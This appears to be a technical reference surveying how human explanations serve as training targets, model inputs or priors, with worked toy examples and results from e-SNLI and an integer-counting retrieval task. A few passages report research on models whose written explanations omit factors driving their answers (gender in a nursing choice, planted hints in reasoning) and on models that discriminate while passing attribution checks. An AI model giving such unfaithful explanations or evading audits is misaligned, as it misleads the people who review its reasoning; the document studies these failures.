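# Human explanations as training targets, model inputs or priors: which uses change what a model relies on

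## Human explanations, model reliance and the three ways to train on explanations

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples that people have labelled, such as a film review with its verdict or a scan with its diagnosis. A yes-or-no label carries only one bit of information (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, 2018), although the annotator has read and understood the whole example. Learning from human explanations is an attempt to collect more of that understanding by having the annotator also show why the label is right, either by marking part of the input or by writing a sentence. Annotators often volunteer such reasons when they have the chance, according to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

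Research on using human explanations to train models goes back at least to 2004. Researchers have hoped that explanations would let models learn from fewer examples and lead them to base their answers on the features people consider relevant. The second effect is harder to check, because a model can give a correct answer, and even a sensible reason, while basing the answer on other features of the input.

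### One explanation, three uses

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) reprint one of the pairs. The premise is "A 2-3 year old blond child is kneeling on a couch", the hypothesis is "The child has brown hair", and the label is contradiction. The annotator highlighted *blond* and *brown* as a rationale, an explanation in the form of marked parts of the input, and then wrote a free-text explanation: "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond." The free-text explanation conveys that the two colours exclude each other, which the highlights cannot express.

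When the explanation is a *target*, the model learns to output the sentence (or mark the two words) as well as the label. When it is an *input*, the model reads the sentence alongside the premise and hypothesis to predict the label, so each new pair needs an explanation too. For a pair about a red-haired boy, that might be the sentence about the blond child, retrieved from the training data. When the explanation is a *prior*, training favours parameters that make the label depend on *blond* and *brown* but not on *couch*, and the trained model sees only the premise and hypothesis.

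### Reliance, displayed reasons and accuracy

A model's reliance on a feature is how far its answer changes when one changes that feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. For the blond child, replace *blond* with *brown-haired* and see whether the model drops "contradiction"; then replace *couch* with *rug* and see whether it keeps it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this test into a number for language models. For a concept C in a question x, they define the causal effect as

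CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′, of D_KL( P(Y | x with C set to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ).

P(Y | x) is the model's distribution over answers. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

Their opening example shows that a model's explanation can omit a factor that strongly affects its answer. They asked GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits, skills and age, but never gender. Newer models still omit such factors, some much more often than others. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning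 models. Among cases where the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% of the time for one model and 89.9% for another.

Accuracy is also separate from reliance. Tao and Shokri (2025) observe in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that the same training algorithm on the same data can produce models that have similar accuracy but often disagree on individual inputs. So a rise in accuracy after adding explanations does not establish that reliance changed, and reliance may have changed even if accuracy on an ordinary test set stays flat.

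### Spurious and confounded features

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not cause it. SNLI has many such features. For example, *nobody* and *sleeping* appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model with no access to the premise still picks the right label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. They also tested whether the hypothesis alone is enough to write an explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, but a model trained to write explanations from the same hypotheses scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit. Shortcuts that predict the label are rarely enough to produce a correct explanation. This makes explanations informative data, but it doesn't show whether a model that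 learns to write them also stops using the shortcut to choose its label.

The hardest case is a spurious feature that agrees with the relevant one on every training example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of exactly one. The two features are then confounded, so a model that uses either one fits the labels perfectly, and more labels from the same source will not help distinguish them.

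Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on identical transcripts expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on synthetic documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-America positions on economics and culture. Both rules fit the transcripts equally well, and the documents acted as a prior that determined which one the model applied in new domains, though they were not a person's explanations of single examples. How long such an effect lasts is uncertain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*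 reports that, with a different set of documents, the effects of this kind of training tended to disappear after reasoning post-training.

### Attribution and label leakage

Many training methods do not measure reliance by intervention. They use an attribution, a score for each input feature meant to show how much it contributed to a prediction. A common choice is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. An attribution penalty then compares the scores with the human's marks, and Tao and Shokri write the general form as

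L = L_label + λ ‖attr(x) − e(x)‖,

where e(x) is the human mask (1 for highlighted features, 0 for the others) and λ sets how much disagreement costs.

The penalty's weak point is attr(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects results in which a tiny change to the input barely changes a network's prediction but drastically changes its gradient-based attributions. It also describes models that discriminate on real data but get innocuous scores from LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. Both methods query the model on unnatural inputs, where it can behave differently. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty without changing what it relies on.

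Tao and Shokri tested behaviour for this reason. They trained image classifiers to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of the triangles, to which the same rule applies. With 50 training images, evenly split between the classes, models trained on labels alone averaged 71.3% accuracy on the pentagons, and models trained with a gradient penalty averaged 59.6%. Their own method, which reached 83.3%, pulls the network's internal features for the whole image towards its features for the highlighted region and doesn't use attributions.

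Label leakage is a separate problem that mainly affects explanations used as inputs. An explanation leaks when it reveals the label, so that a model can predict the label from the explanation without solving the task. For example, "Would not have brown hair" nearly reveals that the label is contradiction, even without the premise. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, and it predicted the correct SNLI label 96.83% of the time. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that about 97% of human explanations leak the label in e-SNLI and about 85% in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with explanations.

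Leakage in this sense covers more than the crude case described in *RORA* (2024), where the explanation restates or paraphrases the label. Hase and colleagues do not consider it a defect in an explanation, and most good reasons probably do point towards their conclusion. An exception is "A woman is a person", an example from Camburu and colleagues, which supports entailment for one sentence pair and contradiction for another. Leakage is a problem if the model reads, at test time, an explanation written by someone who already knew the answer, because any gain in accuracy may then come from the annotator's knowledge of that answer.

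### Hase and Bansal's framework

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, put the three uses into one notation. An explanation, for them, is whatever a person would answer to the question of why data point x has label y. Training looks for the most probable parameters θ given the inputs X and labels Y:

θ̂ = argmax_θ p(θ | X, Y), where p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ).

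The first factor measures how well the parameters predict the labels, and the second how much weight they had before the labels came in. Y is the target, X the input and p(θ) the prior, and an explanation can enter at any of the three places. (In simple regressions, Hase and Bansal show, one piece of data can do the same job in more than one of them.)

Engineers usually see this in logarithmic form. Training minimises −log p(Y | X, θ) − log p(θ), which is a label loss plus a penalty on parameters. The attribution penalty is one such penalty and is equivalent to a prior proportional to exp(−λ · L_expl(θ)), where L_expl is the disagreement between attributions and highlights. Under confounding, two settings of θ can predict the training labels equally well. Their label losses are then equal, so only the prior determines which has the lower total loss.

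A new input usually arrives without an explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore allow a latent variable Z, something the model does not observe and must retrieve, generate or average over:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ ∫ p(Y | Z, X, θ) p(Z | X) p(θ) dZ.

Z might be a retrieved document, a description of the task or an explanation. They count it as an input along with X.

An explanation, such as a sentence about hair colour, can serve as a prior only once it is translated into a distribution over the network weights θ. Hase and Bansal write this as p(θ | {e}) = I({e}), where {e} is the set of explanations and I is the interpretation, either built in by the designer or learned. Much depends on the interpretation, because two highlighted words could mean that the model should respond strongly to them or that it should ignore everything else. Tao and Shokri also object that penalising a model for relying on the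 wrong reasons does not necessarily teach it the right ones.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyse how an explanation helps learning once someone has chosen how to interpret it. They turn each explanation into a constraint on some measurable property of the model, such as requiring its gradient on feature 1 to exceed its gradient on feature 2. They exclude models that violate the constraints by more than a tolerance τ, and picking a good model from the smaller class that remains takes fewer labelled examples. If the constraint is wrong and τ is tight, this also excludes the best model. Their guarantee covers new data from the training distribution, but does not by itself extend to an out-of-distribution test, where the spurious feature is absent or its correlation with the label is reversed.

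### The families under each role

The main way to use explanations as targets is multi-task training. One network produces both the label and the explanation, and training minimises α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation, with α between 0 and 1. The explanation can influence the label only through the parameters the two outputs share. As of 2021, Hase and Bansal knew of four studies that used free-text explanations this way, and none found that it improved task performance. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to generate coherent explanations without any effect on how it did the task.

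The input role takes more forms. The simplest supplies an explanation with every example, which makes sense when a person is already involved, such as someone giving a learning agent spoken or written corrections. With a *global set*, the model conditions on the same fixed list of up to about a hundred explanations for every prediction, so nobody has to write new ones. *Retrieval* picks a few relevant explanations from the training data for each new input. Finally, a second model trained on human explanations can *generate* one for the new input, or one for each possible answer. In a shorter workshop paper under the same title, Hase and Bansal (2022) added another form, which places explanations among the examples in a language model's prompt. They judged inputs the most promising role, as long as nobody has to write new explanations at test time. They based this on task performance, so their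 result does not show which role changes what a model relies on.

Regularisers are the most direct priors. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) gives each word of an SNLI pair a 1 if the annotator highlighted it, or if it appears in the free-text explanation and is not a common function word. Training uses these marks to supervise the model's attention, and at test time the model sees only the premise and hypothesis. This reduces the sentence about the blond child to *child*, *brown*, *hair* and *blond*, and loses the logic connecting them.

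A second family of priors uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to map text directly to parameters. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to convert verbal feedback on an agent's failed attempt into a small weight update. The feedback comes from a model rather than a person, but the paper compares two of the roles an explanation can have, input and prior. Agents often failed to follow the feedback when it was in their context. With the weight updates, a 4-billion-parameter agent beat Reflexion, a method that leaves the feedback in context, by 13.9% in success rate on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. The higher success rate does not show which features the agent's actions depended on.

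Automatic labelling looks least like a prior. Hancock and colleagues asked people whether a sentence suggests that two named persons are married, and why. One annotator answered yes, because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A parser turns that explanation into a small program, which then labels thousands of unlabelled sentences. The program makes the parser's interpretation explicit, so its mistakes are visible. For example, "right before" can be read as *immediately before* or as *to the right*, and the system discards any reading that mislabels the example the person was explaining. With 30 explanations, the resulting classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 50.1, compared with 41.8 from 3,000 ordinary labels and 55.0 from 10,000. But the classifier trains on the generated labels and may use any feature that predicts them, including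 ones no annotator mentioned. Hancock and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to control what the model relies on.

In models that explain before answering, the human explanation is a training target for the part that writes explanations, and the written explanation is an input to the part that answers. In one design by Camburu and colleagues, the answering part receives only the explanation, so the label has to depend on it. But the explanation may itself depend on spurious words in the input, and then the label will depend on them too. A language model that reasons before answering also has access to the prompt when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes the path from prompt through written reasoning to answer from the shortcut directly from prompt to answer, and Young's planted hints could affect the answer through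 that shortcut.

Hartmann and Sonntag divide the field into four techniques: regularising feature importance, the usual choice for highlights; parsing explanations into labelling rules, the usual choice for free text; multi-task learning; and explain-then-predict pipelines. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the first two use explanations as priors, multi-task learning uses them as targets, and the pipelines straddle categories. None of the four covers retrieved explanations. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that directly compare techniques. In one that did, Pruthi and colleagues used highlights for both regularisation and multi-task learning, and found that multi-task learning needed more training examples and did slightly worse.

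## What each use can change in a two-feature model

Hase and Bansal's claim that one piece of data can have the same effect in more than one role is based on two small regressions. The effects are equivalent only if the extra data distinguishes one model from another, which confounded features prevent.

### The same information in different roles

Hase and Bansal describe a student estimating a slope θ and a teacher who wants to change the estimate. The student assumes that y equals θx plus normally distributed noise, and starts with a normal prior over θ. The teacher can add a target, by copying one of the student's data points and giving the copy a new label, or change the student's prior. Either method can produce any estimate the teacher wants.

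They give no numbers, so the ones here are this reference's own. If the noise and the prior both have variance 1, and the prior has mean m, the most probable slope is

θ̂ = (m + Σxy) / (1 + Σx²).

With prior mean m = 0 and the single data point (1, 1), the estimate is 1/2. Adding the target (1, 2) moves it to (0 + 1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1. Moving the prior mean to 1 instead gives the same estimate, (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1. In general, adding a target (1, y′) gives the same estimate as moving the prior mean to (2y′ − 1)/3. This formula is the interpretation of the new label as a prior mean, and it depends on the data point the student already had.

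The two routes give the same slope but different uncertainty about it. The extra target counts as an observation, so the student's variance for the slope is 1/3, compared with 1/2 after the change of prior. If a further point (1, 4) arrives, the estimate moves to 1.75 with the extra target and to 2 with the changed prior.

Hase and Bansal's other example concerns inputs and priors. Suppose y is proportional to x, and a switch t sets the slope to β when t = 0 and β + γ when t = 1. One can feed t to the model as an ordinary input and fit y = βx + γtx, or treat t as information about which model is right and use a prior that puts all its weight on the slope β or on β + γ. With β = 2, γ = 3, x = 4 and t = 1, both give 20. An instruction to give travel times by car can likewise be treated as an input to a language model or as information about which function the model should compute. Hase and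 Bansal caution that extending the argument to neural language models would take a more formal analysis.

There is a recent parallel in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model's behaviour using rewards or preferred answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait that happens to go with the preferred answers. Developers can filter the data, subtract a score for the trait from the reward, or steer the model's internal activations towards the trait during training. They can also add a prompt that asks for the trait during training and remove it afterwards. The prompt then accounts for the trait, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. All four methods cancel the same term in the underlying mathematics, but methods that are equivalent in a simple model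 can perform differently in a real network. In a test with five planted traits, they usually reduced the trait, but by different amounts, and filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Let x₁ be 1 if the bird is a waterbird and 0 if it is a landbird, and let x₂ be 1 if there is water behind the bird and 0 if there is not. The correct label is y = x₁. In the training photographs, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the only training inputs are (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

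A linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits these data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Three of the solutions look like this:

| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), waterbird on land | (0, 1), landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| f = x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reliance on the background is simply w₂ here. It can be anything, because every training photograph repeats the condition w₁ + w₂ = 1.

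Ordinary gradient descent on this model changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so if they start at zero they finish at (½, ½), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, describe a similar result for a simple two-layer linear network. Training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares if the network's weights start out large, and at the one with the smallest sum of absolute values if they start out small. The sum of absolute values is 1 for all three models in the table, so it does not favour the bird either.

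The default can also depend on units. Recording the background as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1 changes the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights to w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, so the background accounts for 0.8 of the output. Any preference for the bird has to come from something other than the labels.

### As a prior: penalising the background

Suppose an annotator marks the background as irrelevant and a designer translates the mark into a penalty on w₂. The total loss is then

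(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²,

which is zero only at (1, 0), for any positive λ. The explanation has settled what the labels left open, without costing any accuracy on the training data.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear models in general in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They consider several attributions, such as the gradient, the effect of deleting a feature and the effect of replacing it with its value from another example. In a linear model, the squared penalties on these attributions differ only by a positive constant factor. In the bird example, with equally common classes and centred features, that factor is 1 for the gradient, 1/4 for deletion and 1/2 for replacement. The penalties therefore select the same solutions once λ is rescaled to offset the factor.

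The proof assumes that some model fits the labels as well as possible without the penalised feature. This assumption fails if the relevant feature is noisy. Suppose both features and the label are coded as −1 or 1, the relevant feature x₁ is wrong in 10% of training examples, and the background feature x₂ always matches the label. Minimising the average squared error plus λw₂² then gives w₂ = 0.36/(0.36 + λ). The weight on the background is 0.5 when λ is 0.36, and reducing it to 0.1 requires a λ of 3.24. Raising λ always worsens the fit to the training labels, so the designer has to decide how much of that fit to give up.

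Many training setups also penalise the relevant weights, for instance through weight decay. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) proves that, for a class of linear classifiers trained for a large margin, penalising the spurious weights more heavily than the causal ones is enough to make the causal-only classifier preferred. In the bird example, a penalty λ₁|w₁| + λ₂|w₂| selects (1, 0) whenever λ₂ exceeds λ₁. But if the penalty uses squared weights, the exact fit with the smallest penalty has w₂ = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), so a penalty nine times as strong on the background still leaves it a weight of 0.1.

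One plausible penalty, which Fel and colleagues analyse, fails even in a linear model because it acts on the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. For a squared loss ½(f − y)², the gradient with respect to x₂ is (f − y)w₂, which is zero whenever the model fits the label, even if it uses only the background. Blanking out x₂ during training leaves w₂ at its starting value, so the background affects the output again when it returns at test time. Replacing x₂ with the value from a random other photograph does drive w₂ to zero, because the background then varies while the label stays the same.

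### Zero gradient, full reliance

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so checking it at one input checks it at all of them. A nonlinear model has no such property. Consider

f = 3x₂² − 2x₂³.

This function is 0 at x₂ = 0 and 1 at x₂ = 1, so it fits every training label. Its gradient with respect to x₂ is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both points, so the gradient penalty is zero for any λ. But the model ignores the bird and misclassifies both kinds of unusual photograph.

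On inputs of 0 and 1, this function gives the same outputs as f = x₂. The penalty applies to one and not the other only because they differ between 0 and 1, at values that no photograph has. Real networks can come close to this without cubic terms. A steep sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−20(x₂ − ½))), rises from almost 0 to almost 1 but has a gradient below 0.001 at both training values.

Attribution methods that cover the full change in the feature do detect the problem. Replacing x₂ with the opposite value changes the output by 1, and integrating the gradient along the path from 0 to 1 also gives 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over small random shifts of the input, hardly helps. With shifts of standard deviation 0.1, its score is −0.06, compared with 1 for the linear model f = x₂.

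Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Even if the gradient in the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the fitted function can still change when that feature changes. The change becomes small only if the functions are very smooth to begin with. They also fitted a small network to two-dimensional data. Its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature close to each training point, but it curved between the points until a strong penalty on the weights straightened it. Such smoothing can also flatten the model's response to relevant features.

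Their remedy is to change the irrelevant feature during training and require the label to stay the same. In the bird example, this creates the missing photographs, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water, and no model that depends on x₂ fits them. The changes have to be large enough, because moving x₂ from 0 to 0.1 raises the cubic model's output by only 0.028.

Covering many irrelevant features at once with random perturbations is also hard. Heo and colleagues analyze a case with D irrelevant features that each equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90. They therefore recommend combining perturbations with a gradient penalty.

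More explained examples from the same source would not rule out the cubic model. New photographs from the training distribution are all (0, 0) or (1, 1), where the model's gradient is zero, so it never violates the constraints on them. It therefore meets the guarantee from Pukdee and colleagues, who bound how often a model that satisfies the constraints on k explained examples will violate them on new ones. The bound tightens as k grows and the range of possible violations becomes simpler.

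The penalty can also fail if it acts on a network's internal features instead of its inputs. Suppose two hidden units h₁ and h₂ start out equal to x₁ and x₂, and the penalty applies to the weight on h₂. Training can change the earlier layer so that h₁ equals x₂, then set the weight on h₂ to zero. The penalty is zero, but the output still depends only on the background. Fel and colleagues observed a version of this in an image classifier, where the background moved to a new direction in the network's activations. They countered it by recomputing the penalised direction during training.

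### As a target: predicting the explanation too

Fel and colleagues distinguish reliance from *expression*, which is what a model's outputs or activations contain. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on recognising harm without expressing any in its answer. Using an explanation as a training target directly constrains expression, but whether it also affects the predicted label depends on what the explanation and label outputs share.

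Let f be the label output and g the explanation output. If f and g share no parameters, the explanation loss has zero gradient with respect to every parameter of f, so training produces the same f as training on the labels alone. The model could therefore write flawless explanations about birds while using the water to classify.

If both outputs are computed from a single hidden unit h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, with f = ah and g = ch, the effect depends on the content of the explanations and which photographs they cover.

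If every explanation is "because of the bird", the target never varies, so adding a constant to g is enough to produce it, and the hidden unit can still follow the background. An explanation such as "there is a waterbird" varies between photographs, but in the training data it is true exactly when there is water. Setting h = x₂ then gives the right label and explanation for every training photograph, so the explanation is as confounded as the label.

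The result changes if annotators also describe some unlabelled photographs in which bird and background disagree. The explanation output must then be 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so cu₁ = 1 and cu₂ = 0. This makes u₂ zero, so the shared hidden unit depends only on x₁. The label output therefore can't use the background, even though the labels themselves don't distinguish the two features.

This depends on the shared layer having only one unit. With two, h₁ can equal x₁ and h₂ can equal x₂. The explanation output then uses h₁, while the label output can fit the training labels using either unit. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove more generally for linear regression that if the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, some optimal solution gives each task the same result as training it alone. They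 conclude that a designer has to limit the size of the shared layer to force any transfer, although a layer that is too small makes the tasks interfere.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) states a similar limit in terms of information. The total information a shared layer can convey about several targets is at most its capacity plus the overlap among the targets. Suppose bird and background are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the layer can carry one bit. If the explanation always reports the bird correctly, it uses that whole bit, so the layer can't pass any information about the background to the label output. A two-bit layer could carry both features, and the hidden layers of a modern language model can carry far more than two bits.

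Spare capacity only shows that the spurious solution remains available. Training may still prefer the other one. Lippl and Lindsey show that, when a simple two-output linear network fits both tasks with the smallest possible weights, it also minimises

2 Σ_d √(β²_d,explanation + β²_d,label),

where d runs over the input features and β is each feature's total weight in an output. This makes it cheaper to use one feature for both tasks than a separate feature for each. Suppose the explanation output has to equal x₁. The cost is then 2.83 if the label also uses x₁, 3.24 if it uses an even mixture and 4 if it uses x₂. Without the explanation task, all three cost 2. So an explanation target can break the tie in favour of the bird, even in a network with room for both features.

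Training a model to predict explanations as well as labels favors reliance on the bird only if the explanation data distinguish bird from background. If the explanations cover only the confounded photographs, the solutions with the smallest weights use the same mixture of features for label and explanation, but any mixture will do. The combined measure of weight size for the two tasks is 2.83 whether the model uses only the bird or only the background, so both label and explanation could depend on the background. Lippl and Lindsey use the smallest-weights solution to approximate what gradient descent finds from a small starting point, so the preference for shared features may be weaker in practice.

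When a model writes its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is also a training target. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much the reasoning helps to separate two candidate models, using −log of the probability that they agree on both reasoning and answer. If the answers differ on 1% of inputs but the reasoning differs on half of them, the measure is about 0.69. Ruling out the wrong candidate then takes roughly one-seventieth as many examples as with answers alone.

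Altabaa and colleagues' main theorems concern errors on the training distribution. Applying their measure to the confounded birds is this reference's own extension. Suppose one model answers from the bird and writes about the bird, while another answers from the background. If the second model can only write about the background, a single training example rules it out. If it can write about the bird while still answering from the background, the two models agree on every training example, the measure is −log 1 = 0, and no amount of this training data can distinguish them. Using reasoning as a training target therefore helps to the extent that the network's structure ties the answer to the reasoning.

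### As an input: reading "use feature 1"

Suppose the model now reads a message with each photograph, either "use feature 1" or "use feature 2". To a network trained from scratch, these messages are two arbitrary symbols, and it has to learn what they mean from the training data.

When the two features agree on every photograph, both messages lead to the same label, so the data cannot determine which feature the model should use for each message. There are four ways to assign one of the two features to each message, and all four fit the data. One swaps the meanings, and another uses the background whichever message is given. Collecting more messages for the same kind of photograph does not rule out any of them.

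Two examples with disagreeing features would be enough to choose among the possible assignments of instructions to features. If the input (1, 0) has label 1 with "use feature 1" and label 0 with "use feature 2", only the intended assignment fits. Such examples can come from outside the bird task. A language model has been trained on many texts where following an instruction and ignoring it lead to different continuations, so it may already have a usable interpretation before it sees the first photograph. Pretraining does not guarantee this. In Hase and Bansal's integer-counting task, a pretrained model failed to use explanations to separate correlated features.

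Even when the model interprets the message correctly, the effect may last only while the message is in the input. The message "use feature 1" changes which feature determines this answer but not the weights, so without it the model again relies on whatever mixture of the two features it learned in training.

Giving the model an example's own explanation as input also leaks the label. Let e be 1 if the explanation reads "there is a waterbird" and 0 if it reads "there is a landbird". In training, e always equals the label, so it acts as a third confounded feature, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 fit the data. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each feature a weight of one third.

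For a landbird on water, the right output is 0. If a person looks at the photograph and writes the explanation, e is 0 and the output is 1/3, which rounds to the right label. This is better than the earlier ½ because the annotator looked at the bird. If the system instead retrieves an explanation from a similar training photograph, it may well pick another scene with water and therefore a waterbird. Then e is 1, the output is 2/3 and the model is wrong. Hase and Bansal avoid part of this problem by never giving their model an example's own explanation during training. This also keeps training closer to testing, where new inputs have no explanation of their own.

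### Conditions for a change in reliance

The calculations give a condition for each use, which experiments on real networks can support or contradict.

- A prior changes reliance if its penalty can reach zero only when the output stops responding to realistic changes in the marked feature. It also needs a model that fits the labels without that feature, or else a penalty strong enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Where the penalty controls only local gradients, attributions may improve while accuracy on conflicting inputs stays the same.

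- A target changes reliance if the explanations distinguish the relevant feature from the spurious one on at least some training inputs, and if the label output shares parameters with the explanation output. The shared part also has to be narrow, or training has to favour reusing features strongly enough. Otherwise the model can learn to explain well and go on answering as before.

- An input changes reliance if the model has learned what explanations mean from cases where the features disagree, and if the explanation does not simply supply the answer. On a conflicting input, replacing an explanation that names one feature with one that names the other should then change the prediction.

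## Explanations retrieved as inputs: the integer-counting task

Hase and Bansal arrived at explanations as inputs partly by elimination, since explanations as targets had not improved accuracy and explanations generated by a second model had brought no lasting gain. In their 2022 paper, Hase and Bansal listed the cases they knew of in which free-text explanations had improved performance on a language task. Nearly all used explanations as inputs: one model read a fixed list, another retrieved explanations from its training data, and a third, with 280 billion parameters, had them in its prompt. (The exception was a prior that reduced each explanation to a bag of words.)

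They also saw advantages in using retrieved explanations as inputs. An explanation in the input can give a model a fact or task description that it would otherwise have to infer from labels. Retrieval also avoids the cost of obtaining new explanations at test time, which could leak the label, and it can search hundreds of thousands of existing explanations, far more than a fixed list can hold.

All this assumes that an explanation written for one example helps with another. The sentence about the blond child explains one label, but it may not help with the next pair. Hase and Bansal therefore built an artificial task in which they could control how much an explanation for one example helps with others.

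### The counting task

Each input is a sequence of 20 integers with a label of 1 or 0. One of Hase and Bansal's examples starts with 962 and 1, and its other 18 integers include two 80s, one 40, two 27s and seven 17s. Its label is 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s.

The first two integers determine which numbers to count. The first, the *index*, stands for a set of four integers. For example, 962 always stands for (80, 40, 17, 27). The second, the *indicator*, is 1 if the first pair of those integers decides the label and 2 if the second pair does. With index 962 and indicator 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s. The explanation is the index followed by its four integers, here (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

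The pair that does not decide the label is a distractor. In the standard data, it points to the same label as the causal pair in half of the sequences and to the opposite label in the other half. In the example, both pairs point to the same label because there are also more 17s than 27s.

The training set has 5,000 sequences but only 500 index values, so ten sequences share each explanation. Hase and Bansal call each index value a task. The test set has 50,000 new sequences with the same index values. In principle, a model could memorise which integers go with each index and not need the explanations.

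Hase and Bansal compare the index to the topic of a question, which helps one find a relevant document, and the indicator to the question itself, which determines what to look for in the document. The comparison does not extend to label leakage. Most human explanations in e-SNLI reveal the label on their own, whereas in the counting task the same five numbers accompany sequences with either label, so the explanation alone does not reveal the answer.

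### Retrieval step by step

The model consists of a retriever, which finds explanations, and a classifier, which predicts the label. For a new sequence x:

1. The retriever f turns x and every explanation e in the training data into vectors. It scores each explanation by the inner product of the two vectors, so that p(e | x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x)).
2. It keeps the highest-scoring explanations, 36 in the main experiment, and divides them by score into six sets of six.
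3. The classifier reads x followed by one set E and gives a probability for each label. It does this for every set.
4. The model adds up the six predictions, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that set:

p(y | x) = Σ_E p(y | x, E) p(E | x).

The sum allows ordinary labels to train the retriever. Suppose there are only two explanations, and the retriever gives probability 0.8 to the one with the matching index and 0.2 to the other. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with the matching explanation and 0.5, chance level, with the other. The total probability of the correct label is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. Training raises this total by moving more retrieval probability to the matching explanation, even though nobody has marked which explanation is relevant.

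Excluding an example's own explanation during training loses no information in the counting task, because nine other training sequences have an identical explanation. But with human explanations, the model can use only what people wrote about other examples.

The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. Hase and Bansal report these accuracies on the test set:

| Model | Training sequences | Accuracy |
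|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 5,000 | 62.2% |
| No explanations | 50,000 | 87.11% |
| Learned retrieval | 5,000 | above 98% |
| Learned retrieval, index removed from the sequences | 5,000 | 54.7% |

Explanations for 5,000 sequences helped the model more than labels for another 45,000. A learned retriever did as well as a perfect one, which always returns explanations with the matching index, and about 7 points better than one with no training on the task.

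The benefit of explanations depends on how hard the missing information is to infer. When the 5,000 training sequences covered only a few index values, the classifier without explanations did as well as one that had the right integers appended to every input.

Removing the index lowered the accuracy of learned retrieval from 98.6% to 54.7%, not far above guessing. The useful explanations were still in the training data, but the retriever had no feature it could use to find them.

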